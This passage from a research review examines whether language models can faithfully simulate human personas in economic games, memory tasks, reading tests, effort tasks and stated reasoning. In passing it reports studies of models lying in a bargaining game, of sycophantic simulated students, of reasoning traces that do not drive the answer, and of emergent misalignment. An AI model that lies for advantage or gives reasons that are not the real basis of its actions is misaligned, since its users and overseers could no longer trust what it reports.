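In one sample answer, a model estimated that extremely liberal players would send $6.50, slightly liberal ones $5.50, slightly conservative ones $4.50 and extremely conservative ones $3.50. The variance of those averages is 1.25. Based on the model's estimates of the spread within each group, the variance within groups is about 4.1, so politics would account for about 23% of the total variance.

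The table gives the median over nine attributes of the rank correlation, followed by the median error in eta-squared.

| Question to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more trusting? | 0.80, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.09 |
| The same, after reading the rules | 0.40, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.09 |
| How many dollars would they send? | 0.83, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.21 |

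Reading the rules didn't help the models, and it halved the correlation for two of them. When asked for dollars, the models exaggerated the differences between groups. For openness, every model's estimate was off by more than half of all the variation. The beliefs also changed with the question. The larger Llama ranked age groups in exactly the reverse order of the amounts sent when it hadn't read the rules, and in exactly the same order when it answered in dollars.

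The correlations are rough, since some attributes have only two or three groups. Citizenship has two, so random guessing would give a perfect score half the time. The prompts also asked the model for these beliefs as a researcher studying trust, not as the characters. A poor match therefore suggests a gap between how the model predicts a group will behave and how it plays that group's members, rather than a character acting against its own beliefs. For example, the model may predict that old people will be generous but play them as stingy. That is still a problem for anyone who wants a quick way to check a simulation by asking the model for its predictions.

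Mannekote and colleagues also tried to impose beliefs on characters, as a researcher might to simulate a society where the old trust more than the young. They wrote a ranking of groups into the characters' prompts. When they used the model's own ranking, its correlation with behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero in Gemma. When they changed the ranking slightly, so that it correlated 0.8 with the original, behaviour followed the new ranking poorly, with correlations of 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. With a bigger change, the correlations were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.14 respectively.

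The wording of the prompts may explain some of this failure. They made statements about groups, such as that retired people are more trusting than people who keep house, and a character had to work out what that meant for its own $10. A real retiree might not send more money after reading such a sentence.

The last test did ask the characters themselves. Each played six rounds, with a fresh $10 every time, against a partner who always returned at most $1, $3 or $5. The model, told the partner's rule, forecast what the character would send in each round and then played. The error was the average gap between the forecast $\hat{s}_r$ and the amount sent $s_r$ over $R$ rounds:

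$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |\hat{s}_r - s_r|.$$

The error grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, except in the smaller Llama's games against the two more generous partners.

Some of the forecasts themselves made little sense. One character, a 25-year-old from Arkansas, faced the partner who returned at most $1. The model forecast that he would send nothing in round one, $3 in rounds two and three, and nothing in round four. The partner's rule never changed, so while a man might send $3 every time out of generosity or nothing out of selfishness, it is hard to find a stable preference that explains this sequence.

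### Separating preferences from mistakes

More recent work gives characters explicit priorities, which makes it easier to check whether the characters follow them. Checking is still difficult because a choice reflects both a character's values and how well the character pursues them. A character who puts little into a shared fund may not care about other people, or may not have thought about later rounds.

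Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both at once. Their utility function covers a character's own money $X$, its partner's money $Y$ and the effect on the environment $E$:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\big\{\theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E\big\}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the weight on money, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. $\theta_{eq}$ is positive for someone who dislikes inequality and negative for someone who likes it. $\theta_{env}$ is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1. In a single choice, the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

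For example, a character might care only about money, and value its partner's money as much as its own. It can keep 12 tokens and leave its partner 4, or they can have 9 each. These options have utilities of 0.8 and 0.9. With $\beta = 20$, the character picks the equal split 88% of the time. A second character with the same preferences but $\beta = 5$ picks it only 62% of the time, and a researcher who ignored $\beta$ might conclude that this character was less generous. The full model also allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and occasional random choices.

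Abels and colleagues described 23 sets of priorities in words and had Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 play characters with those priorities. The characters played three games against a programmed partner whose rule they knew: a public goods game, a game in which the players had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and a game in which they harvested a resource that could run out. The characters also answered 15 sets of direct questions, such as how to divide money with someone or how much to give to an environmental cause.

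The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 for the direct questions. These models can play both selfish and selfless characters. Characters meant to ignore their partner's money had an average $\theta_a$ of 0.05 in the games, and those meant to care only about it averaged 0.93.

The exact weights were less stable. A character who should have cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the game about averting a loss, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the resource game. The last figure may be low partly because saving the resource in that game can also bring in more money, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. Direct questions produced different errors. For characters who should have cared only about money, they gave an average weight on money of 0.63, compared with 0.98 in the games.

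The models also did not clearly distinguish between intermediate priorities. Characters with intended weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same estimated weights in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. Most people care somewhat about both money and other things, so a simulated population would need these distinctions more than it would need characters at the extremes.

Without a persona, the models' direct answers suggested that they valued a partner's money about as much as their own and cared a lot about the environment. In the games, however, almost all the weight they put on money was on their own. This gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

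Abels and colleagues fitted their model to a character's choices in one game, then used it to predict the character's choices in a different game. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the character followed its instructions perfectly. This is good evidence that a character can have something like stable preferences, at least when the prompt states its priorities and the games are similar. However, the study used only one wording for each persona and each game, and different mixtures of preferences and mistakes can sometimes explain the same choices.

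### Agreeable on paper

Most persona prompts describe a personality rather than a set of priorities, and models express a persona fairly consistently in words. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested five open models playing various personas in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. It scored inconsistency from 0, when every response expressed the same trait, to 1, when the responses were evenly split. Llama 3.3, the largest of the five, scored 0.07 on happiness when playing happy and sad personas, but 0.40 on politics when playing political ones. The models also had trouble sustaining unattractive traits such as antagonism and carelessness.

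Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. They gave twelve post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, followed by tasks that psychologists have linked to those traits in people. In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

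Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Larger models matched the human direction more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen3, though only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance. The study included no models trained to reason at length.

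These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. In studies of people, some participants really are more agreeable than others. Here, the researchers analysed each model separately, so its scores varied only because of changes in the default prompt, the randomness setting and the run. If a model happens to give slightly more agreeable questionnaire answers in one run, there is little reason to expect more agreeable behaviour in another.

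A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the personality deliberately. Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona and tested whether they could detect it from the models' answers. With the other traits held fixed, the odds that a model was playing this persona were at least 36 times as high when its agreeableness score rose by one standard deviation. The same rise in conformity on the moral dilemmas changed the odds by 38% at most. A self-controlled persona likewise raised questionnaire scores without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over.

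Current models can often act on a trait that works almost like a rule, such as veganism in AgentPersonaBench, but agreeableness doesn't specify what to do when a stranger disagrees about a moral dilemma. The model has to work out how the trait applies, and Han's results suggest that older models often didn't.

Stated preferences can still predict behaviour on average. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) surveyed agents separately and then had them talk to each other. Average agreement fell steadily from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs with a preference gap of 4. An average like this can look human even when what individual agents say in conversation doesn't match their survey answers.

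### The same choice in another setting

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to models by asking general questions and then presenting concrete choices on the same principle. If $P(A)$ is how often a model endorses principle $A$ in general, and $P(A \mid \text{context})$ is how often its concrete choices follow it, the deviation is

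$$D = |P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)|.$$

The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually declined to take a side on the general questions.

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. As Peter, it chose a very attractive woman who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. As Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the average-looking man with the higher salary. It explained this choice by compatibility and didn't mention Kate's sex. (Researchers have also checked models' reasoning against their actions in poker.)

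Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. The general question was about what people do, and Kate needn't be typical. In another example, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five but wouldn't have a car hit two people to save five. A person could consistently hold both views by drawing a line between one death and two. Gu and colleagues show that a model's general answer is a poor guide to its choices, but their average overstates how often the models contradicted themselves.

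Even the writing task around a question can change a model's answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 1.2 million either-or choices from five models without personas, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice either on its own or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On Llama 3.3, changing the task significantly altered the ranking of countries in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

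The same study had the models choose among 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing a death. Their overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates between outcomes, meaning how much of one is worth a unit of another, changed much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

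A company setting prices depends on exchange rates like these. It may already know that parents prefer a good match to a bad one, but not how many dollars the difference is worth to them. The models may have chosen partly to suit each piece of writing, since a Reddit post might call for a more provocative choice than a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate this effect from changes in preference, but either could affect a simulated customer.

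### Inconsistent in the way people are

People are inconsistent too, so a perfectly consistent character would be a poor imitation of a person. This is a serious objection to treating these results as evidence against simulation, because none of the studies gave the same tasks to a matched group of people.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mannekote and colleagues | Beliefs and amounts sent | None |
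| Abels and colleagues | Instructions, game choices and direct answers | No human players, though earlier research had validated many of the direct questions on people |
| Ford and colleagues | Different questions about the same items | None |
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaires and behaviour | Directions of effects in published human studies |
| Gu and colleagues | General principles and concrete choices | None |
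| Trhlik and colleagues | The same choices during different writing tasks | None |

These studies therefore can't show that models are less consistent than people, but they give some reasons to suspect that models are inconsistent in different ways. Ford and colleagues cite research on people who prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. Such cycles occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and serious ones are rare after allowing for random error. Abels and colleagues note that people's answers to established direct questions predict what they choose for real money, whereas the models' answers predicted their play poorly.

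People also tend to be inconsistent in a particular direction. Holt and Laury's subjects were less cautious with large imaginary prizes than with real ones, and people generally say they would pay more than they actually pay. Suppose parents tell the matchmaking service that they would pay up to $900 for a package, but in practice pay no more than $700. The service tests three simulated parents.

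| Simulated parent | Says it would pay | Pays at most | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $700 | $200 |
| B | $900 | $1,100 | $200 |
| C | $900 | $900 | $0 |

C would score best on a consistency test, and A and B would score equally badly. But only A would show the service that it will lose its customers if it charges $900. C is too consistent, and B is exactly as inconsistent as a real parent but in the wrong direction.

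A useful test would therefore compare each of a model's inconsistencies with people's. Ford and colleagues propose asking people the same questions about flights, apartments and hotels that they asked the models, to find out whether people depart from a single set of values as much as the models do, and on the same comparisons.

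## Whether a character has human limits and responds to pay

People contradict themselves partly because they forget. A mother who told a matchmaking service in March that she would pay $900 might forget the figure by May, but a model playing her may still have it in its context.

A persona prompt can say that the character forgets things, but the model then has to imitate forgetting while the information is still in its context. Alternatively, software can impose a real limit, for instance by deleting most of the candidates' profiles from the context before the character replies. The character then can't mention the deleted candidates, however capable the model is.

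### Ten memory tasks

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on nine models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* and compared the results with those of 50 people. The ten tasks included recalling a string of digits, judging whether a word had appeared earlier in a list, answering questions about a passage, finding routes on a memorized map and retelling a story. People studied the longer materials for one to five minutes before the text disappeared.

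The models did each task 50 times with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the task. The human prompt described the model as simulating a participant in a psychology experiment and included the conditions people faced, such as the time limit. The limited-memory prompt added an instruction to behave as realistically as possible and a reminder that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes.

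In a fourth condition, the model had a store with room for four entries, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind. The model read the material, wrote notes in the store, then answered from those notes alone. The table gives average scores for people and for GPT-5.4.

| Task | People | Plain prompt | Human prompt | Limited-memory prompt | Four-entry store |
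|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest string of digits recalled | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Words judged correctly before three errors | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Questions on a passage, out of 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Questions on a map, out of 15 | 11.0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14.9 |
| Similarity of the retold story to the original | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Of these five tasks, retelling was the only one where a prompt alone brought GPT-5.4 closer to people. Across all nine models, the human prompt made almost no difference to digit recall. With the limited-memory prompt, five models still recalled 20 digits, while a Qwen3 model trained to reason dropped to 4.3, well below the human average.

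To compare whole distributions, Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

$$\text{human-likeness} = 1 - \int |F_X(t) - F_Y(t)|\,dt,$$

where $F_X(t)$ and $F_Y(t)$ are the shares of people and of simulated participants who score $t$ or less. The integral is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated participant recalled exactly one digit more than a human counterpart on a 20-digit scale, human-likeness would be 0.95.

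On digit recall, all nine models scored 0.324 with the plain prompt. The four-entry store raised Llama 3.3 to 0.931 but GPT-5.4 only to 0.374, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.324, still recalling all 20 digits. The software capped the number of entries but not their length. Only the instructions limited each entry to one to three items, or at most 12 digits in all, and the strongest models didn't keep to that limit. Claude presumably packed about five digits into each entry.

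The improvement might come from summarizing the text, which loses detail even without a cap on entries. To check this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and a small Qwen3 model write a short prose summary and answer from that. Averaged over the tasks, the four-entry store gave more human-like scores than the summary, whether or not the researchers also asked the model to act human after summarizing. This suggests that limited capacity matters, but the instructions also differed. The researchers asked for imperfect, human-like notes in the store, but for a summary that captured whatever the model would need later.

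Examples of human answers also helped, but only on the task they came from. GPT-5.4's digit scores became more humanlike when it saw five people's complete results on the digit task, but changed little when it saw results from the word task. Digit-task results likewise had little effect on its word scores. A researcher who wanted to simulate memory in a new setting would therefore need human data from that setting.

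### Simulated readers in fifth grade

A reading test makes it easier to say what a character should be able to do, because the text contains most of what a pupil needs to answer the questions and the pupil's age roughly indicates how well they can use it. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They simulated half of the pupils, giving each simulated pupil the same questions as a real one, and used the other half to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ.

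Balog and Bakken prompted six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, and the simulated ones between 95.6% and 98.5%. Balog and Bakken call this a "superhuman bias". The bias was slightly larger in GPT-5.4 than in the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, and writing the prompt in Norwegian hardly changed it in the two models they checked.

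They then built a simulation with a limited memory. The model noted a few facts from the text, software removed the text, and the model answered from its notes. In one version, the model noted four facts before it saw any questions, like a pupil who reads the text once. In the other, it saw a question first and noted two relevant facts, like a pupil who scans for the answer. The table gives the range over the six models. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon measure, applied to the distribution of pupils' scores. The last column is the rank correlation between the questions' difficulty for real pupils and for simulated ones.

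| | Error in average score (points) | Divergence | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.845 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.319 |
| Persona prompt | 26.9–29.8 | 0.634–0.773 | 0.154–0.289 |
| Four facts, noted before the questions | 3.1–12.9 | 0.086–0.188 | 0.202–0.370 |
| Two facts, noted after the question | 22.6–28.1 | 0.418–0.668 | 0.195–0.314 |

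Noting four facts in advance made the scores far more realistic, but the simulated pupils still found different questions hard than real pupils did. Only two of the twelve memory-limited simulations matched the questions' difficulty for real pupils better than random guessing did. Guessing does fairly well on this measure because it gets half of the true-or-false questions right but few of those that require ticking a whole set of boxes, which real pupils also found hardest.

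Two further tests on Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite help to explain the improvement. In the first, the researchers told the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right. This had almost no effect on Llama, but it brought Gemini's score within 7.3 points of the pupils' average. In the second, the researchers randomly changed correct answers from the ordinary persona prompt to wrong ones until the average matched the pupils'. This reduced the divergence to 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini, almost as low as with the four-fact memory (0.093 and 0.086). Most of the improvement in the distribution may therefore come simply from lower scores. But the correlation of difficulty was below 0.1 with random errors and about 0.3 with the limited memory, so the memory limit did shift errors somewhat towards the questions pupils found hard.

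Keeping four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four that the model rated most important. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting the amount of information improves the simulation, not that it reproduces how a child reads. Their simulated pupil picks out facts expertly, records them accurately, and answers with an adult's knowledge of language. A real ten-year-old may miss the point of a text and remember an incidental detail.

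Wang and colleagues got a similar result using simulated readers to predict which of two short biographies people would remember better. Their best model, the small Llama 3, was right about 65% of the time with the four-entry store and 47% with the plain prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The store helped other models less consistently. Predictions this accurate would give a publisher a little help in choosing between two versions of a textbook.

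### Earlier simulations of young children

Older models had seemed able to play less capable characters. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. One conversation includes a story in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer because they overlook that Maxi didn't see the move, while most children of four and a half say the cupboard.

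The simulated children generally gave more correct answers and spoke in longer sentences as their stated age rose. A simulated one-year-old said "Cup-cup! Choco!" But GPT-4 often answered the chocolate question correctly even as a one-year-old. For one simulated child of about two, it accurately noted that the child was too young to understand what Maxi knows, but it gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!", and explained it as a mistake.

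Training data could explain why these results differ from the later ones. The chocolate task is one of the most famous in developmental psychology, and the researchers thought it was probably in the models' training data. To play a three-year-old, a model only needs to know that three-year-olds answer "the drawer". No textbook lists which of 750 Norwegian reading questions a fifth-grader gets wrong, so a model has to infer that from its idea of a fifth-grader. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models told to play weaker students didn't meaningfully suppress their ability to solve the problems, which it calls the "curse of knowledge".

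### Whether the mistakes are human

For some purposes, lower scores are useful only if the mistakes also resemble people's. For example, a teacher practising on a simulated pupil needs the pupil to make mistakes for reasons that teaching can address.

On the digit task, Wang and colleagues found that models and people made different mistakes even when their scores were similar. When people got a string wrong, their answer had the right length only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the limited-memory prompt. Those models often repeated a long string correctly except for a digit or two in the middle, as if they had inserted the mistakes deliberately. Models with the four-entry store tended to recall the beginning and drop the rest. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time in people, 56% with the prompt and 94% with the store. Human errors fall between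 these two patterns, so neither method reproduces the way people forget.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether a simulated student's mistake comes from a misconception. Consider a pupil who answers 63 to 82 − 25 because she always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Explaining how to borrow from the tens should help her. Advice about a different misconception shouldn't, and neither should simply hearing that she is wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of simulated students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, mismatched and generic feedback, the researchers' score is

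$$F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G).$$

A score of 1 means that only targeted feedback works, and a score of 0 means that the content of the feedback makes no difference. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 switched to the correct answer after 91% of targeted explanations, 89% of mismatched ones and 73% of bare statements that the answer was wrong, for a score of 0.10. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.01. The seven models could easily solve the problems and seemed to treat any criticism as a request to solve them again, so a trainee teacher who practised on such students would learn that every explanation works.

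The test disadvantaged the models in two ways. The prompt gave them the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to infer what the student believed. The researchers also didn't give the same feedback to real students, some of whom would surely find their own mistake after hearing "try again", so a real class might score well below 1. Still, it is implausible that students who hold a misconception would succeed almost equally often with relevant and irrelevant explanations.

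Training can improve the score, by as much as 0.56 in this study. However, another model wrote the training examples to show the ideal response to each kind of feedback. They taught the simulated students to follow the researchers' theory of how students learn, which may differ from what students do. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. It also cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and too polished in their language.

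Researchers can also supply the errors directly. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced a plausible mix of students' bugs only after researchers told it the common errors and how often students make them. Here, as with the characters who reason to a set depth in the 11–20 game, the human limits came from the researchers.

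### Fifty cents for each correct answer

People also perform below their ability because effort is unpleasant, and they try harder when they are paid for it. Economists study this with real-effort tasks, chores such as counting the zeros in a table. Almost anyone with enough patience could do the task, so the score is supposed to show how hard someone worked.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight of these tasks, mainly to find out whether participants in online experiments could have a model do the work for them. They often could, as the models averaged 100% on adding three numbers and 94% on decoding letters. The models did much worse on counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits (27%), copying a string of symbols from an image (37%) and solving a small sudoku (25%). A person would probably find the counting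 and copying dull rather than difficult, so models struggle with different tasks than people do.

The researchers also compared five prompts. Four either offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer or said there was no payment, and some of these also told the model that it was a human participant in an academic experiment. The fifth, a neutral prompt, mentioned neither payment nor a human participant. Every model did every task 20 times with each prompt, which gives 3,680 answers per condition.

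| | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No role given | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Role of a human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

Accuracy with the neutral prompt was 68.5%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With this many answers, an average effect of three percentage points would very probably have shown up. Effects on a single model and task are much less certain, because one extra correct answer in 20 runs changes the score by five points. Most differences at that level were within ten points in either direction, with no clear pattern.

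The request to act human was weak because the prompt also told the model to solve each task as accurately as possible, which discouraged mistakes. Belotti and colleagues also ran no human participants. They based their claim that people would respond differently on earlier research showing that pay affects human effort, so the study doesn't establish how large an effect a $0.50 bonus should have had on these tasks. Each run was a separate request with no memory of the last, which ruled out practice and fatigue effects, yet they contrast the models' flat accuracy with the way people improve with practice and get tired.

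### What a promise of money can test

A bonus motivates a person because she can spend it, and because the work costs her time and attention that she would rather use on something else. She also has to believe that the experimenter will pay. None of this applies to the models. Nobody paid them, they had nothing to buy, and the run ended with the answer. The offer was a sentence in the context, like any other detail of the scene. (People, too, choose differently when the money is imaginary.)

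The experiment can still test a simulation. If pay makes people more accurate, a model playing a paid participant should be more accurate than the same model playing an unpaid one, even if no money changes hands. A simulation could reproduce this treatment effect by imitation alone. An economist who used these models to choose a bonus for real workers would wrongly conclude that bonuses are a waste of money.

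Belotti and colleagues go too far when they explain the result by saying that models have no effort to adjust because the wording of a prompt doesn't change the underlying computation. Many of the models could write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answered, up to a cap of 2,048 tokens including the answer. However, the study compared accuracy between conditions rather than the amount of reasoning.

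The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model does. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o. When a prompt described a task as meaningless, the models wrote less and did the task worse. A promise of $1,000 raised the motivation they reported and made them more likely to choose the paid task over another, but it didn't reliably improve their work. Models may therefore reproduce the familiar idea that people prefer paid work without putting in extra effort when promised pay.

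Money has a clearer effect when it changes which answer is best. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), two players divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said the tokens were worth to them. If both have a true value of 10 and say so, each gets 50. If one claims 30 while the other still says 10, the first gets 75, but a penalty of 80 for lying reduces that to −5. The five models that reasoned before answering lied less often as the penalty rose, while a Llama model that didn't reason hardly changed. In another game, where the incentive was only a verbal restatement, changing it had about a third as much effect as changing how the instructions described the player's goal.

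The $0.50 bonus belongs with the verbal incentives, because the number of zeros in a table is the same whatever the pay. The price of a matchmaking package is different if the simulated parent has a budget. A company could give her $3,000 for the package and other expenses, and have software subtract whatever she spends. The price would then limit what else she could buy, as it does for a real parent, even though the model itself would lose nothing by overspending.

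## Whether stated reasons explain the action

Suppose a simulated parent turns down the $1,000 package and writes that she has only $400 left. The service might respond by offering a cheaper package, but this makes sense only if her stated reason is a good guide to why real parents refuse. Whether it is depends on three questions about her reasoning trace, the text a model writes about its thinking before or alongside an action.

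1. Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the refusal?
2. Does the refusal follow from the trace?
3. Does the trace resemble the reasons real parents have?

The reason a character gives may not determine the model's decision, and even if it does, most people may decide for a different reason. A model playing a parent might refuse every expensive offer whatever the character's budget, and mention the budget only because it is a plausible excuse. The refusal would still follow from the trace, and plenty of real parents would recognize the reason, but giving the character more money wouldn't change her answer. Or the budget might determine the model's reply, while most real parents refuse out of distrust.

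### Whether the model uses its written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with problems that Gemma 2, a small open model, had solved correctly. They altered one step of the model's reasoning, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the error should carry through to the answer. It did so only 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

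The alterations differed between the two sets because only the maths problems had their numbers changed. When Jia and Mu also changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic from the harder set, the error carried through 64.5% of the time. The model therefore seems to rely on its written reasoning mainly when a task is difficult for it. Jia and Mu point out that relying on the text doesn't make it a full account of the computation. They didn't test role-play, but if the pattern holds there, a simulated parent's stated reasons would be least informative when the refusal is routine.

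It is also hard to tell which parts of a trace mattered by reading it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen3 models finish maths problems 50 times from each point in their reasoning, and counted how often they reached their original answer. If that share is $V$ before a step and $Q$ after it, the importance of the step is

$$A = Q - V.$$

In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered, in almost interchangeable remarks, whether it had set the problem up wrong. The first remark changed nothing, but the second led it to a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than the best score that measurement noise would allow. A company that reads a simulated parent's reasoning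 to find the sentence that settled the decision could easily pick the wrong one.

### A model playing Darwin

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it accepts what its character says. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, because they would have believed some claims that a modern model has learned are false. Victorian physicists, for example, thought that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

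| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. If $s$ is its score for a new statement, and $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_T$ are its average scores for false and true ones, the rescaled score is

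$$\frac{s-\bar{s}_F}{\bar{s}_T-\bar{s}_F}.$$

The score is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. If playing Darwin makes the model treat the aether as real, the aether's score should rise towards 1.

Two further tests looked at behaviour. In one, after the model had made the claim in character, a user replied that many experts disagreed. In the other, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim.

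A persona prompt alone made Llama 3.3 identify itself as the character every time, but left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged. The researchers then tried training. The lightest version used 300 question-and-answer examples in character. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, used a written description of the character's outlook and then the model's own reflections in that role. For comparison, the researchers also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, leads a model to endorse harmful claims on many other subjects.

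| Training of Llama 3.3 | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only loosely comparable with Darwin's beliefs because it concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The other two rows are easier to compare. After light training, a model can speak fluently as Darwin while still representing his errors as errors, but deeper training starts to change how it represents them. The effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen model, which stood by the character's false beliefs 42% of the time after Open Character Training.

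Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the lightly trained Darwin says that the aether carries light. When challenged, he replies that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin might well have said the same, so backing down doesn't prove disbelief. But when the claims were accepted in their time and are still true, the lightly trained characters stood by them 65% of the time, so modesty can't explain most of the difference.

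The probe is also open to question because, as the researchers acknowledge, it may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than belief. Its scores were still somewhat related to behaviour. The lightly trained characters defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and about 7% of those one standard deviation below.

A simulation doesn't need the model to believe anything, but it does need the character's beliefs to affect later choices, and after light training they did so only about a third of the time. A model playing a distrustful parent might say in its first message that matchmakers are crooks, then judge the next offer as if the service were honest. (The models in the Trust Game had a related problem, since their beliefs about who trusts strangers often didn't match how they played those people.)

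### Pot odds and cautious mistakes

Process fidelity is whether an agent's conclusion follows from its stated reasoning and whether its action follows from its conclusion. This is hard to check in a sales chat because there is no agreed rule for getting from reasons to a decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used Texas Hold'em poker, where a simple calculation provides such a rule.

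A player facing a bet can fold, call by matching it, or raise it. Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips, a call costs $c$ chips, and the player's chance of winning, known as equity, is $e$. Ignoring later bets, a call gains on average

$$eP - (1-e)c = e(P+c) - c.$$

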